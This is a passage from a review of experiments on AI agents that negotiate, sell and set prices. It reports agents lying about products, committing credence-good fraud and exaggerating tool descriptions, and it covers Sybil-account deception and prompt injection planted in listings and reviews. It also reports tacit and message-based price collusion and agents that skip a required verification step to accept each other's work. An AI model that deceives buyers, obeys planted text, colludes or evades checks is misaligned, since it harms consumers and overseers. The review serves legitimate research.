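With a true patience of 0.9, five of the nine models did better as buyers when the prompt described the buyer as less patient. GPT-4o-mini's average payoff rose by 278 and GPT-5-mini's by 234 when the prompt put patience at 0.7. The theory treats impatience as a weakness, so these gains are hard to explain. They are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Liang and Xu picked each model's best setting after seeing the results. They also kept the other side's prompt fixed. If both principals can write whatever number they like, each agent has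 good reason to ignore the other's number.

Commercial agents aren't usually given a patience value. Pactum's agents, which negotiate small supplier contracts for Walmart, are given terms, acceptable ranges and fallback rules instead. When Liang and Xu removed patience from the prompts, negotiations took longer, but the vendors ranked in the same order.

### The same model with different people's instructions

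Most people who send an agent to bargain will give it a few sentences, or a page, of instructions. *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, studies how much these instructions matter when everyone has the same goal.

The agents negotiated the price of a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote instructions for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting them. The more of the $4,000 their agents won, the bigger their bonus. Someone whose agents averaged $2,000 across the two roles received $2.

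*Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers, reports that 299 people wrote instructions for agents and 304 others negotiated over the car themselves. The agents all ran on the same model, and buyers' agents met sellers' agents in a round-robin tournament, with up to 12 rounds per negotiation. Who had written the two sides' instructions accounted for about 73% of the variation in how the agents split the $4,000.

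eLLMo reports that the variance in results was 16.5% higher among agents than among human negotiators, even though the agents shared a model. That difference is modest, since it makes the typical distance from the average only about 8% larger. The gap in equal splits was larger, with about 35% of deals between humans dividing the money 50/50, compared with 14% of deals between agents. People may split evenly because they would feel awkward asking for more, and an agent has no such reason unless its instructions include one.

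Imas and colleagues report that personal characteristics, such as personality and gender, explained about 17% of the variation, while a numerical representation of what people wrote explained 63%. The agents didn't know who their principals were, so these characteristics could affect results only through the instructions. Sometimes the effect was the reverse of that in human bargaining. According to eLLMo, women got worse results than men when they sold the car themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's.

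*Agentic Interactions* (2026) introduces the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what its principal wants. If this ability varies as much as the results suggest, two people with identical subscriptions could get quite different prices. But some of the variation could come from differences in effort, since not everyone will spend an hour on practice runs for a $2 bonus.

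eLLMo concludes that the author of the instructions matters more than the model. The 73% figure can't show this, because a model that never changes can't explain any of the variation. The better evidence is a slide from a talk by Imas, which says that better models made "not much of a difference". It gives no figures and doesn't name the models.

### A tournament of negotiators

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, collected instructions for AI agents through an open competition. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Agents from 254 people competed in a preliminary round and agents from 197 in a final round, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. The final round covered the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair negotiation was only about price. The other two involved several issues, so each side could concede on what mattered less to it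 and gain on what mattered more.

The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached agreement more often in all kinds of negotiation. When they agreed, they tended to get less for themselves, while dominant agents got more. In the negotiations with several issues, warm agents still earned more points overall because they reached a deal more often.

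For example, suppose an agent gets 500 points if there is no deal, as in the competition. A friendly agent might reach a deal 95% of the time and earn 2,000 points per deal. A ruthless one might reach a deal only 70% of the time but earn 2,300 points per deal.

friendly: 0.95 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 500 = 1,925

ruthless: 0.70 × 2,300 + 0.30 × 500 = 1,760

The ruthless agent gets better terms in every deal it makes but still ends up behind. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a real case. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it had learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value.

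Every agent in the competition was told that it could walk away, so a rude agent risked losing the deal. Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has to stay because its alternatives are very poor. The participants also chose their own style, so those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects.

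The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared for each negotiation by reasoning step by step about its goals, the importance of each issue and when to walk away, and it hid this reasoning from the other side. Another successful agent tricked its opponents into revealing their best offers, a tactic similar to the planted instructions described in the next section.

### Why aggressive instructions did so little in Project Deal

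These results seem to conflict with Project Deal, where telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. This may be partly because the two studies counted different things as instructions. Anthropic adjusted for the asking prices that people gave in their interviews, because a higher asking price could simply mean better goods. But an asking price is also an instruction, and it strongly affects the final price if the two sides split the difference. Participants in the car experiment could tell their agents where to open, how quickly to concede and when to walk away, so their results could vary widely even if tone made no difference.

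Patience in Liang and Xu's experiment fits this explanation because it changes which offers an agent should accept. The competition fits less well because warmth is mostly a matter of tone. Warmth has opposite effects on the number of deals and the terms of each deal, so an aggressive agent could end up no better or worse off overall. But Anthropic measured sales and prices separately, so it should have seen opposing effects unless they were too small to detect with so few participants.

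People also put different amounts of work into their instructions. Project Deal's participants gave one short interview and never saw their agents practise. Competitors got feedback from the preliminary round and had five days to test their agents before the final round.

The effect of instructions may also depend on the model. GPT-4o-mini, which ran every agent in the competition, was the model most prone to loss-making deals in Liang and Xu's study. A detailed preparation routine could help such a model a great deal but add little to Opus 4.5, which is far better at planning on its own. Instructions would then matter less as models improve. Imas's slide about better models would be evidence against this if the instructions still produced a wide range of results with those models. To settle this, researchers would have to give the same instructions to weak and strong models from several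 vendors.

### Agents that don't use a strong position

A buyer with three other offers can demand a better price than one with none, but only if her agent uses those offers. *LLM Rationalis?* compares four language models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adapted to the situation, while the models tended to start at an extreme of the range in which a deal was possible and move toward a fixed point, however strong their position was. More capable models were no better at adapting.

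Liang and Xu's agents drifted towards an equal split instead of an extreme, but they too underused their bargaining position. Moving from the weaker patience setting to the stronger one raised the shop's share by about 31 percentage points, when it should have risen by about 78. When flagship models faced other vendors' flagships, the rise was only slightly larger, at about 35 points. Agents for shops with high demand also misjudged when to bluff. They were least likely to pretend that demand was low when the shop was impatient, which is when pretending should, in theory, help most.

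Both studies suggest that differences in bargaining power affect the outcome less when current agents negotiate. This helps the weaker side, such as a tenant who has to find a flat by the end of the month, and costs the stronger side money. Companies that sell negotiating agents therefore have a reason to train this tendency out of them.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares how 216 people, several language models and "Bayesian" agents performed in a bargaining game. The Bayesian agents were designed for that game and use probability theory to estimate what the other players will accept. They earned the most by making aggressive proposals, although the other players often rejected them. The language models proposed more cautious trades and earned about as much as the people did.

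Aggression worked there but often backfired in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, perhaps because a refusal had different consequences. A player who can make another proposal loses little when the first one fails, but an agent whose opponent walks away gets nothing more from that negotiation.

### Choosing how much to delegate

Users also have to decide how much of the bargaining to hand over. They can ask an AI for advice, have it coach them while they negotiate, or let it negotiate for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with 243 participants in group negotiations, people preferred the AI that gave advice, but groups gained the most when they had access to the one that negotiated for them.

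Preferring advice can be reasonable. Someone may enjoy bargaining, or may want to approve each offer because she doesn't trust the agent with her limit, and the evidence on leaked limits gives her good reason for caution. The result is also a group average, so it doesn't show that everyone who delegates will do better. But if people choose the help they like best, companies will have more reason to make agents pleasant to work with than good at getting better prices.

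## Deception, false identities and planted instructions

Even the best negotiating agent can overpay if the seller lies about the goods. Lies also hurt honest sellers, because wary buyers offer everyone less. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how this can destroy a market, using the example of used cars. "Lemon" is American slang for a car that turns out to be defective.

### When buyers can't tell good from bad

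Suppose a good used car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, and its owner would sell it for $8,000. A bad one is worth $4,000 to a buyer, and its owner would take $3,000. If buyers could tell the cars apart, both kinds would sell. If they can't, and half the cars are bad, a buyer will pay no more than the average value:

0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $4,000 = $7,000

Buyers offer too little for the owners of good cars, who keep them. Once buyers realise that only bad cars are left, the price falls to $4,000 or less. A surplus of $2,000 is lost for each good car that doesn't sell.

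If 30% of the cars are bad, buyers will pay up to $8,200 and the good cars still sell. At 40%, buyers will pay only up to $7,600 and the good cars disappear from the market. A fairly small increase in fraud can therefore end honest trade.

AI agents could make this problem better or worse. A buyer's agent can easily ask a seller dozens of questions, but the seller's agent can answer them all with convincing lies.

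### Lying with and without money at stake

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI sellers would lie without being told to. Its simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, had ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, and each run lasted ten rounds. In every round, sellers decided what to make, how well to make it and how to describe it. Buyers saw the description, the price and the seller's past ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying. They could then give the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

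A good product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. The price depended on the *advertised* quality, so a seller who passed off a poor product as a good one received $8 for something that cost $2.

In a second version of the market, sellers could back their claims with escrow, meaning money that a third party holds until the seller has kept its side of the deal. A seller put up $8 to back a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a poor product could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the $8. These were the payoffs per product:

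| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a poor product honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as a good one | $6 | −$4 |
| Tells the same lie with escrow, and the buyer challenges it | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, a lie backed by escrow earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. Lei and colleagues point out that this is less than the $4 from an honest sale once *p* is above one-quarter. But a seller could spend only $18 a round on production, enough for nine poor products or four good ones. Nine lies earn 54 − 72*p* dollars and four honest sales earn $16, so if the escrow doesn't come out of the same $18, lying is more profitable overall until buyers challenge about 53% of false claims. A cheated buyer gains $7 by challenging, so a rational buyer would always do so.

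With ratings alone, sellers lied in an average of 45.8 of 357 sales per run (13%). With escrow available, they lied in 14 of 461.6 (3%). Buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485, and sellers' profits rose from $1,234 to $1,625. As Akerlof's model would suggest, trustworthy claims helped mainly by bringing more good products to market. Honest sales of good products rose from 216 to about 365 per run, which accounted for nearly all of the buyers' improvement apart from about $127 that came from fewer lies.

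Escrow seems to have worked mostly as a deterrent. The sellers who still lied made a total profit of $84 per run, exactly $6 on each of their 14 sales, so apparently none of them lost any escrow. They may have lied only about products they hadn't backed with escrow, or buyers may not have challenged them.

The experiment was also a hard test for ratings, because buyers had so much money that they bought everything on sale, even from sellers with terrible ratings. A bad rating never lost a seller a sale, so a seller that cared only about profit would have lied every time. GPT-4o lied much less often, though the exact rate is uncertain. The paper also reports 131.6 false listings per run with ratings alone, which is hard to reconcile with 45.8 deceptive sales if everything sold.

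Escrow made little difference when Lei and colleagues told sellers that competitors had cut their prices. Sellers lied in 8.0 sales per run with escrow and 9.8 without it, a gap well within the variation between runs. When the pressure came from higher platform fees or an urgent debt, escrow nearly eliminated lying. Oddly, with ratings alone, sellers under any of these pressures lied far less than sellers under none. The sellers under pressure could also message each other, which may explain the difference.

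### Newer models selling real products

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models than GPT-4o, and used real products instead of imaginary goods. The products were paid data tools, such as programs that look up the price or rating of an item on Amazon. Ten tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products, and another ten competed to answer questions about Instagram accounts. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which questions each one could answer. Four of the Amazon tools couldn't answer any.

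Each tool had a seller's agent that could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The agent's only instruction was to get the tool selected more often, and it could see a real example of the tool's output. The buyers' agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, chose a tool for each of 360 questions per round, based only on the descriptions.

Sellers on all five models in the study began to claim that their tools could do things they couldn't. With Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the exaggeration stayed mild, and buyers got their answers about as often as before. Sellers on Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated much more. By the end, about half of what a typical description promised was missing from the example output the seller had seen, so the false claims were not honest mistakes. The sellers also copied the most popular descriptions, until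 the tools all sounded alike.

Buyers' agents then did little better than guessing. The share of Amazon questions they got answered fell from 88–89% to 29–31%, close to the 28% that random choice would have given. For Instagram questions, the share fell from 74–80% to 40%. The agents picked the first tool listed for 61–79% of questions, and the best Amazon tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 11%.

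Tang and colleagues compare this to a market for lemons, where low prices drive good products out. In this case, buyers believed that all the tools cost the same, so the good ones stayed on sale but lost their customers to worse ones.

The buyers' agents in this experiment had less information than buyers on a real platform usually would. They saw no ratings and started afresh with each question, so they couldn't avoid a tool that had just failed them. All ten sellers in each market also used the same model, which may have helped their descriptions converge.

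Adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools returned made Gemini's exaggeration mild. But a seller who profits from exaggeration has little reason to add that sentence. A platform could instead punish false claims through a seller's reputation. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies this approach, which a later section covers.

### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

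Some lies are hard to detect even after the purchase. A driver whose mechanic replaces the gearbox may never learn that a $20 part would have fixed the problem. Economists call such services credence goods, because customers have to take the seller's word for what they need. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market of this kind with GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller.

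Four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer had either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and fixed both. A buyer gained $10 if the problem was fixed, and a buyer who bought no treatment received $1.60. A dishonest seller could use the cheap treatment on a big problem, use the expensive one on a small problem, or charge for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

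Erlei and Meub gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between buyer and seller, or to maximise buyer and seller's combined payoff. The table shows the results over 16 rounds when buyers couldn't recognise individual sellers or check which treatment they had received. The first row comes from a 2011 experiment in which people played nearly the same game.

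| Sellers | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Average price | Buyer's payoff per round | Seller's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | $5.35 | $1.21 | $2.36 |
| AI, no objective | 99.8% | $4.66 | $1.61 | $2.04 |
| AI, own payoff | 100% | $3.95 | $2.50 | $1.31 |
| AI, fairness | 1.7% | $4.37 | $5.55 | −$0.01 |
| AI, combined payoff | 6.4% | $3.43 | $6.23 | −$0.82 |

GPT-5.1 cheated almost every time unless its instructions gave it a reason to care about the buyer. A single sentence of instructions lowered the fraud rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero. People committed fraud at a rate between the two.

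Buyers did better than in the human market in all four cases, partly because the sellers' agents competed harder on price. Erlei and Meub also compared their results with human markets under three other sets of rules. Across all four sets, buyers always did better than in the human markets when the sellers' objective was fairness or the combined payoff, but they did better in only four of eight comparisons when sellers had a selfish objective or none.

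Human buyers are also a weak benchmark, since their $1.21 was less than the $1.60 they would have received by staying away. Agents buying from sellers with no objective averaged $1.61.

The payoffs in the markets with the most fraud also seem inconsistent with the reported fraud rates. If sellers always use the cheap treatment, each sale creates an average surplus of 0.5 × 10 − 2 = $3, so the four buyers and four sellers can together earn at most about $12 a round. The reported payoffs add up to about $15. Either the fraud rates or the payoffs seem to be wrong, which makes the comparison with human markets less reliable for dishonest sellers than for honest ones.

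### How cheap offers can encourage fraud

The buyers' agents mostly looked for low prices and ignored how those prices affected the seller's incentives. Suppose a buyer can check which treatment she received, so the seller can't charge her for the wrong one. These two sellers have the same costs as in the experiment:

| Seller | Price of cheap treatment | Price of expensive treatment | Seller's profit | Buyer's expected gain |
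|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | $7 | $1 on either treatment | $5 |
| B | $3 | $6 | $1 on the cheap one, $0 on the expensive one | $2 |

Seller B looks like the better deal but earns money only from the cheap treatment, so it has a reason to use it on everyone. Seller A earns the same from either treatment, so it has no financial reason to lie. GPT-5.1's buyers didn't reason this way. When selfish sellers competed for them under this rule, prices settled near Seller B's, and fraud continued.

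Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had mixed effects. When buyers couldn't check treatments and sellers had no objective, it raised the buyers' combined payoff over 16 rounds from $103 to $184. With selfish sellers, it cut that payoff from $160 to $55, below the $102 they would have earned by staying away. The buyers kept returning to sellers that cheated them, as long as the price was low enough.

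Making sellers legally responsible for fixing the problem worked more consistently, at least in a one-round version. Every buyer took part, although selfish sellers still overcharged. Without any rules, buyers almost always did not take part unless sellers were maximising the combined payoff.

The firm that deploys a seller's agent chooses its objective, so it matters whether honesty is profitable. Fair sellers roughly broke even when buyers couldn't check the treatment. When buyers could check it but couldn't recognise individual sellers, fair sellers earned $0.85 a round, compared with $0.69 for sellers with no objective and $0.54 for selfish ones. All the sellers in each market had the same objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fair seller could survive among selfish competitors.

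### One seller with many accounts

Ratings discourage lying only if sellers can't escape them. In TruthMarketTwin, sellers could wipe their ratings and start again. When the market relied on ratings alone, they did so about 11 times per run. On a real platform, a seller could also run many accounts at once, which is known as a Sybil attack. AI makes this easier because one model can write listings for every account, each in a different style.

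*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated this attack in a used-car market with 12 seller accounts and 12 buyers' agents. One deceiver secretly ran zero, three, six or nine of the seller accounts. All its cars were in poor condition and worth $5,000 each, but it advertised them as better. A buyer who paid $30,000 for one would lose $25,000.

Each account had its own reputation, the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When an account's reputation fell below 0.3, the deceiver abandoned the account and opened a new one, which started at 0.8. A buyer therefore couldn't tell a returning deceiver from a newcomer by reputation alone.

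With three accounts, the deceiver took less than 5% of all sales revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model. Buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 bought more from the deceiver than those running on Gemini 3 Flash. Nine accounts made up three-quarters of the market, so these revenue figures mean that buyers on all three models avoided most of the bad listings.

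But buyers also bought less overall. Bids fell from about ten per step with three false accounts to about six with nine. Karten and colleagues attribute this to growing suspicion, which would fit Akerlof's model. But there was also less worth buying, because the total number of accounts stayed at 12 and honest sellers fell from nine to three as the deceiver added accounts. The experiment can't separate the effect of suspicion from that of having fewer honest sellers.

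Buyers saw at most five randomly chosen listings at a time, which helped the deceiver. If every account had one listing, a buyer would see only false listings about 16% of the time with nine false accounts, and never with three.

The deceiver could probably have done more damage by dropping its accounts sooner. Their reputations tended to fall to between 0.4 and 0.5, while those of honest sellers stayed close to 1, so an attentive buyer had a useful warning sign. Dropping each account at a reputation of 0.7 instead of 0.3 would have hidden that sign better, but the deceiver would have had to open more accounts.

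Buyers' agents didn't make full use of the warning even when it was there. Karten and colleagues told them to check each car's price, description and seller reputation for inconsistencies. With six false accounts and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer, this instruction cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30% and brought buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. Karten and colleagues also trained a model to detect the false accounts, which a later section covers.

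### Fake praise, fear and planted instructions

A seller can also try to manipulate the buyer's agent directly. Microsoft tested five ways of doing this through a business's description in a simulated market of restaurants and contractors. One description claimed awards and certificates that the business didn't have, another cited invented reviews and customer numbers, and a third made alarming claims about competitors.

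The other two used prompt injection, which means planting text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. This can work because an AI model receives both its principal's request and the seller's listing as text, and may not keep track of which one it should obey. A planted instruction can make the agent stop looking for the best restaurant, whereas a false award can mislead it while it is still looking. Microsoft tried a basic version and a stronger one that used a made-up emergency.

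Microsoft compared how many payments the manipulative business received with each description, out of a possible three, and with an honest description:

| Buyer's model | Fake awards, invented reviews and fear | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
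| GPT-4o | More payments | Often all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | More payments, especially with fake awards and reviews | Often all payments |
| Qwen3-4b | More payments, especially with fake awards and reviews | Often all payments |

The models that resisted best usually averaged less than one payment out of three, but Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.6 in the restaurant market with the stronger planted instruction. A seventh model, Qwen3-14b, rarely managed to pay anyone, so its low numbers don't mean it resisted manipulation.

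The models that resisted planted instructions were mostly the same ones that resisted ordinary persuasion. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model when it came out in 2024, fell for both, as did the much smaller GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. A shopper who chooses a small model to save money may therefore get an agent that is easier to fool and worse at negotiating.

These tests used a few fixed texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored them, but a real attacker could keep rewriting a listing until something worked. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show how well current ones resist planted instructions. Newer evidence on ordinary false claims is less reassuring. Tang and colleagues' sellers misled both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without planting any instructions, although both are far more capable than any model Microsoft tested. A more capable model can be better at resisting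 planted instructions and still have no way to check whether a description is true.

None of these simulations measured how often sellers try such tricks in real shops, or how much money buyers lose to them. Both will depend partly on what platforms filter out before an agent reads a listing.

Planted instructions can also harm sellers. In one test from *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a collection of tests for agents that use websites, a user asks an agent to review a product based on other customers' reviews. An attacker has hidden an instruction in one of those reviews to post a false safety warning with a low rating. If the attack works, the seller loses customers because of a defect that doesn't exist. The false review appears under a real user's name, so it is harder for a platform to recognise as fake and more likely to mislead the next buyer's agent.

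## How agents set prices: collusion, price wars and missed trades

Sellers can overcharge buyers without lying to anyone, as long as none of them cuts its price. Human sellers sometimes agree to this in secret. Pricing agents may not need an agreement, because each can learn from experience that if it cuts its price, its rivals will cut theirs. In experiments, agents have also undercut each other until they went bankrupt, or held out for a better price until it was too late to trade.

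### The competitive price and the monopoly price

The standard test is a simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two sellers offer slightly different versions of a product that costs $1 to make. A seller that raises its price loses some customers to its rival, but not all of them. With 100 potential customers, the first seller's sales are:

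q₁ = 100 × w₁ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + 1), where w = e^((2 − price) ÷ 0.25)

Each seller's weight *w* shrinks as its price rises, and the 1 stands for people who buy nothing.

The competitive price is the one at which neither seller can earn more by changing its own price while the other's stays the same. In this market it is about $1.47. The monopoly price, about $1.93, is what a single owner of both businesses would charge to maximise their combined profit. The formula gives these profits per period, to the nearest ten cents:

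| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| $1.70 | $1.70 | $30.40 | $30.40 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $33.70 | $33.70 |
| $1.66 | $1.93 | $41.20 | $20.00 |

Calvano and colleagues measure how far sellers have moved from competition towards monopoly with an index:

index = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

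The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. If both sellers charge $1.70, the index is (30.40 − 22.30) ÷ (33.70 − 22.30), or about 0.71. Some studies calculate the index from prices instead of profits, which would give 0.50 here because $1.70 is halfway between the two benchmark prices. Results from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

### Why a price cut may not pay

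If both sellers charge $1.93, that price is hard to sustain. When A cuts its price to $1.66, its profit rises by $7.50 and B's falls by $13.70 (last row of the table). B then has a reason to cut its price too, and prices drift down towards $1.47.

But A may expect B to retaliate. If A's cut leads to even one later period in which both charge $1.47, A earns $11.40 less in that period than it would have at $1.93, a loss larger than its gain from the cut. A is then better off leaving its price alone, and so is B. Economists call this tacit collusion, because neither seller has promised the other anything. It depends on sellers seeing and remembering each other's prices and caring about later profits.

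High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a seller may not have learned that it would earn more by charging less. Calvano and colleagues therefore use the term only when retaliation keeps prices up.

### Algorithms that learned to retaliate

Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from trial and error. The program keeps a table of estimates of how much long-run profit each price would bring, given the prices both sellers charged last time. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each period the program updates one of them. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the rule was:

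new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The 0.95 means that profit in the next period counts almost as much as profit now. At first the program chooses prices at random, then it increasingly picks those with the highest estimates. It starts with no information about the market and can't communicate with its rival.

In 1,000 repetitions with two sellers, the index averaged 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

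To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging $1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly $1.54. Prices usually recovered after five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices, which couldn't retaliate, priced almost competitively. So did programs that put little weight on future profits. These results are good evidence that the high prices came from retaliation rather than poor learning.

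The programs learned very slowly, though. In one typical setting they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, which would be about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then meet rivals it hadn't trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original training time.

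### Language models start with high prices

Language models can set prices without this training, as soon as they have instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the same market for 300 periods. Each agent was given its own cost, a price ceiling, the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. It wasn't told the demand formula or that its rival was an AI. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating or retaliating.

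Fish and colleagues tried two endings to these instructions, with 21 runs of each. In the "profit" ending, they told the agent that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the "undercutting" ending, they encouraged riskier experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Over the last 50 periods, both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the profit wording, and total profits came close to those of a monopoly. The undercutting wording gave the agents no new information, since agents with the profit wording consistently said yes when Fish and colleagues asked them whether a lower price would sell more. The two wordings differed in emphasis, and a shopkeeper would have no reason to suspect that either could raise prices.

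Some agents given the profit wording charged more than the monopoly price, which costs both sellers and buyers money. At least some of the high pricing was therefore a mistake rather than successful collusion.

Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and Fish and colleagues classified 221 of those as closer to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the plans affected prices, they reset the market to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by about 4 cents on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Those 4 cents are less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

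The evidence of retaliation is also weaker than for Q-learning. When one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was about 1 cent lower in the next period with the profit wording, and about a fifth of a cent lower with the undercutting wording. These are responses to ordinary price movements, and an agent might respond more strongly to a large cut. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that language models overcharge than that the threat of retaliation keeps their prices high.

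Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2, so high pricing isn't limited to an old model. They also note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand platform Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. A simulation with two sellers can't show whether those tools have raised prices. A business owner who asked the AI whether it would lead them to collude might get false reassurance, since GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked it that question.

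Real agents may also be able to send each other messages. The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending businesses, which compete with each other in a version called Vending-Bench Arena. According to Karten and colleagues, leading models formed price cartels there without being instructed to. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 Andon Labs post about Claude Opus 4.6, in which agents colluded through the communication channels available to them. Neither group reports how often this happened or how much prices rose, so these cases show that agents can fix prices by talking, but not how large the problem is.

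### What brought prices back down

If one sentence in a prompt can raise prices, another might lower them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested this and two stronger interventions, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in Fish and colleagues' market. Each price in the table is an average over seven runs, and the index is based on prices instead of profits.

| Intervention | Price, undercutting wording | Price, profit wording | Index, profit wording | Runs above the competitive price, profit wording |
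|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.40 | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | $1.45 | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty for overcharging | $1.43 | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | $1.29 | $1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

DeepSeek's agents colluded less than GPT-4's, but not much less than Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs. If both sellers charge $1.73, the profit-based index is about 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the Q-learning programs.

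The warning said that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties for sustained high prices. The warning more than halved the index, but prices stayed above the competitive level in nearly all the runs with the profit wording.

The penalty worked better, although the agents didn't know it existed. Garra's simulated regulator kept a running total for each seller. Every period, it reduced the total by 10% and added 15% of what the seller had overcharged. It then multiplied the total by a probability of detection, which rose when prices stayed high, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit.

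A seller that holds the monopoly price for a long time overcharges by about 45 cents on 36.5 units, or $16.50 per period, and its running total levels off at about $24.70. With a 66% chance of detection, the penalty is $16.30. The seller keeps only $17.40 of its $33.70 profit, less than the $22.30 it would earn at the competitive price. The agents saw only that high prices now earned them less. A real regulator would find this harder to set up because it would need to know the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from a formula.

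The third seller had the largest effect. It picked a price between about $1.43 and $1.52 each period, wasn't a language model and didn't try to win. Its presence lowered the competitive price for the other two sellers to $1.39, and they charged even less. Garra warns that prices so low may reflect too much competitive pressure rather than a healthy market.

One possible explanation is that the third seller ignored everyone else's prices, so the other two couldn't draw it into retaliation. The number of sellers is probably not the whole reason, since Calvano and colleagues' programs still reached an index of 0.64 with three learning sellers. But the two studies used very different agents, and Garra tested only one model in a few runs.

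### Does collusion outlast its cause?

Garra's interventions were in place from the start, but a firm or regulator that discovers collusion later has to stop agents that already have a history together. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied this problem, though its main experiment was about checking work rather than prices.

Two agents each tested a piece of code, then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rules allowed them to accept only after reading the complete record of the other's tests. Each agent could send only two messages of at most 200 characters, and the records were at least 2,000 characters long, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject. But each agent earned 10 points for judging the other's work correctly, and the work was usually good, so accepting usually earned more points. Cahyono counted mutual acceptance as collusion.

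Cahyono saved 15 pairs of agents per model at the moment their collusion had formed, then continued each pair under different conditions. These were the shares of later rounds in which both agents accepted:

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
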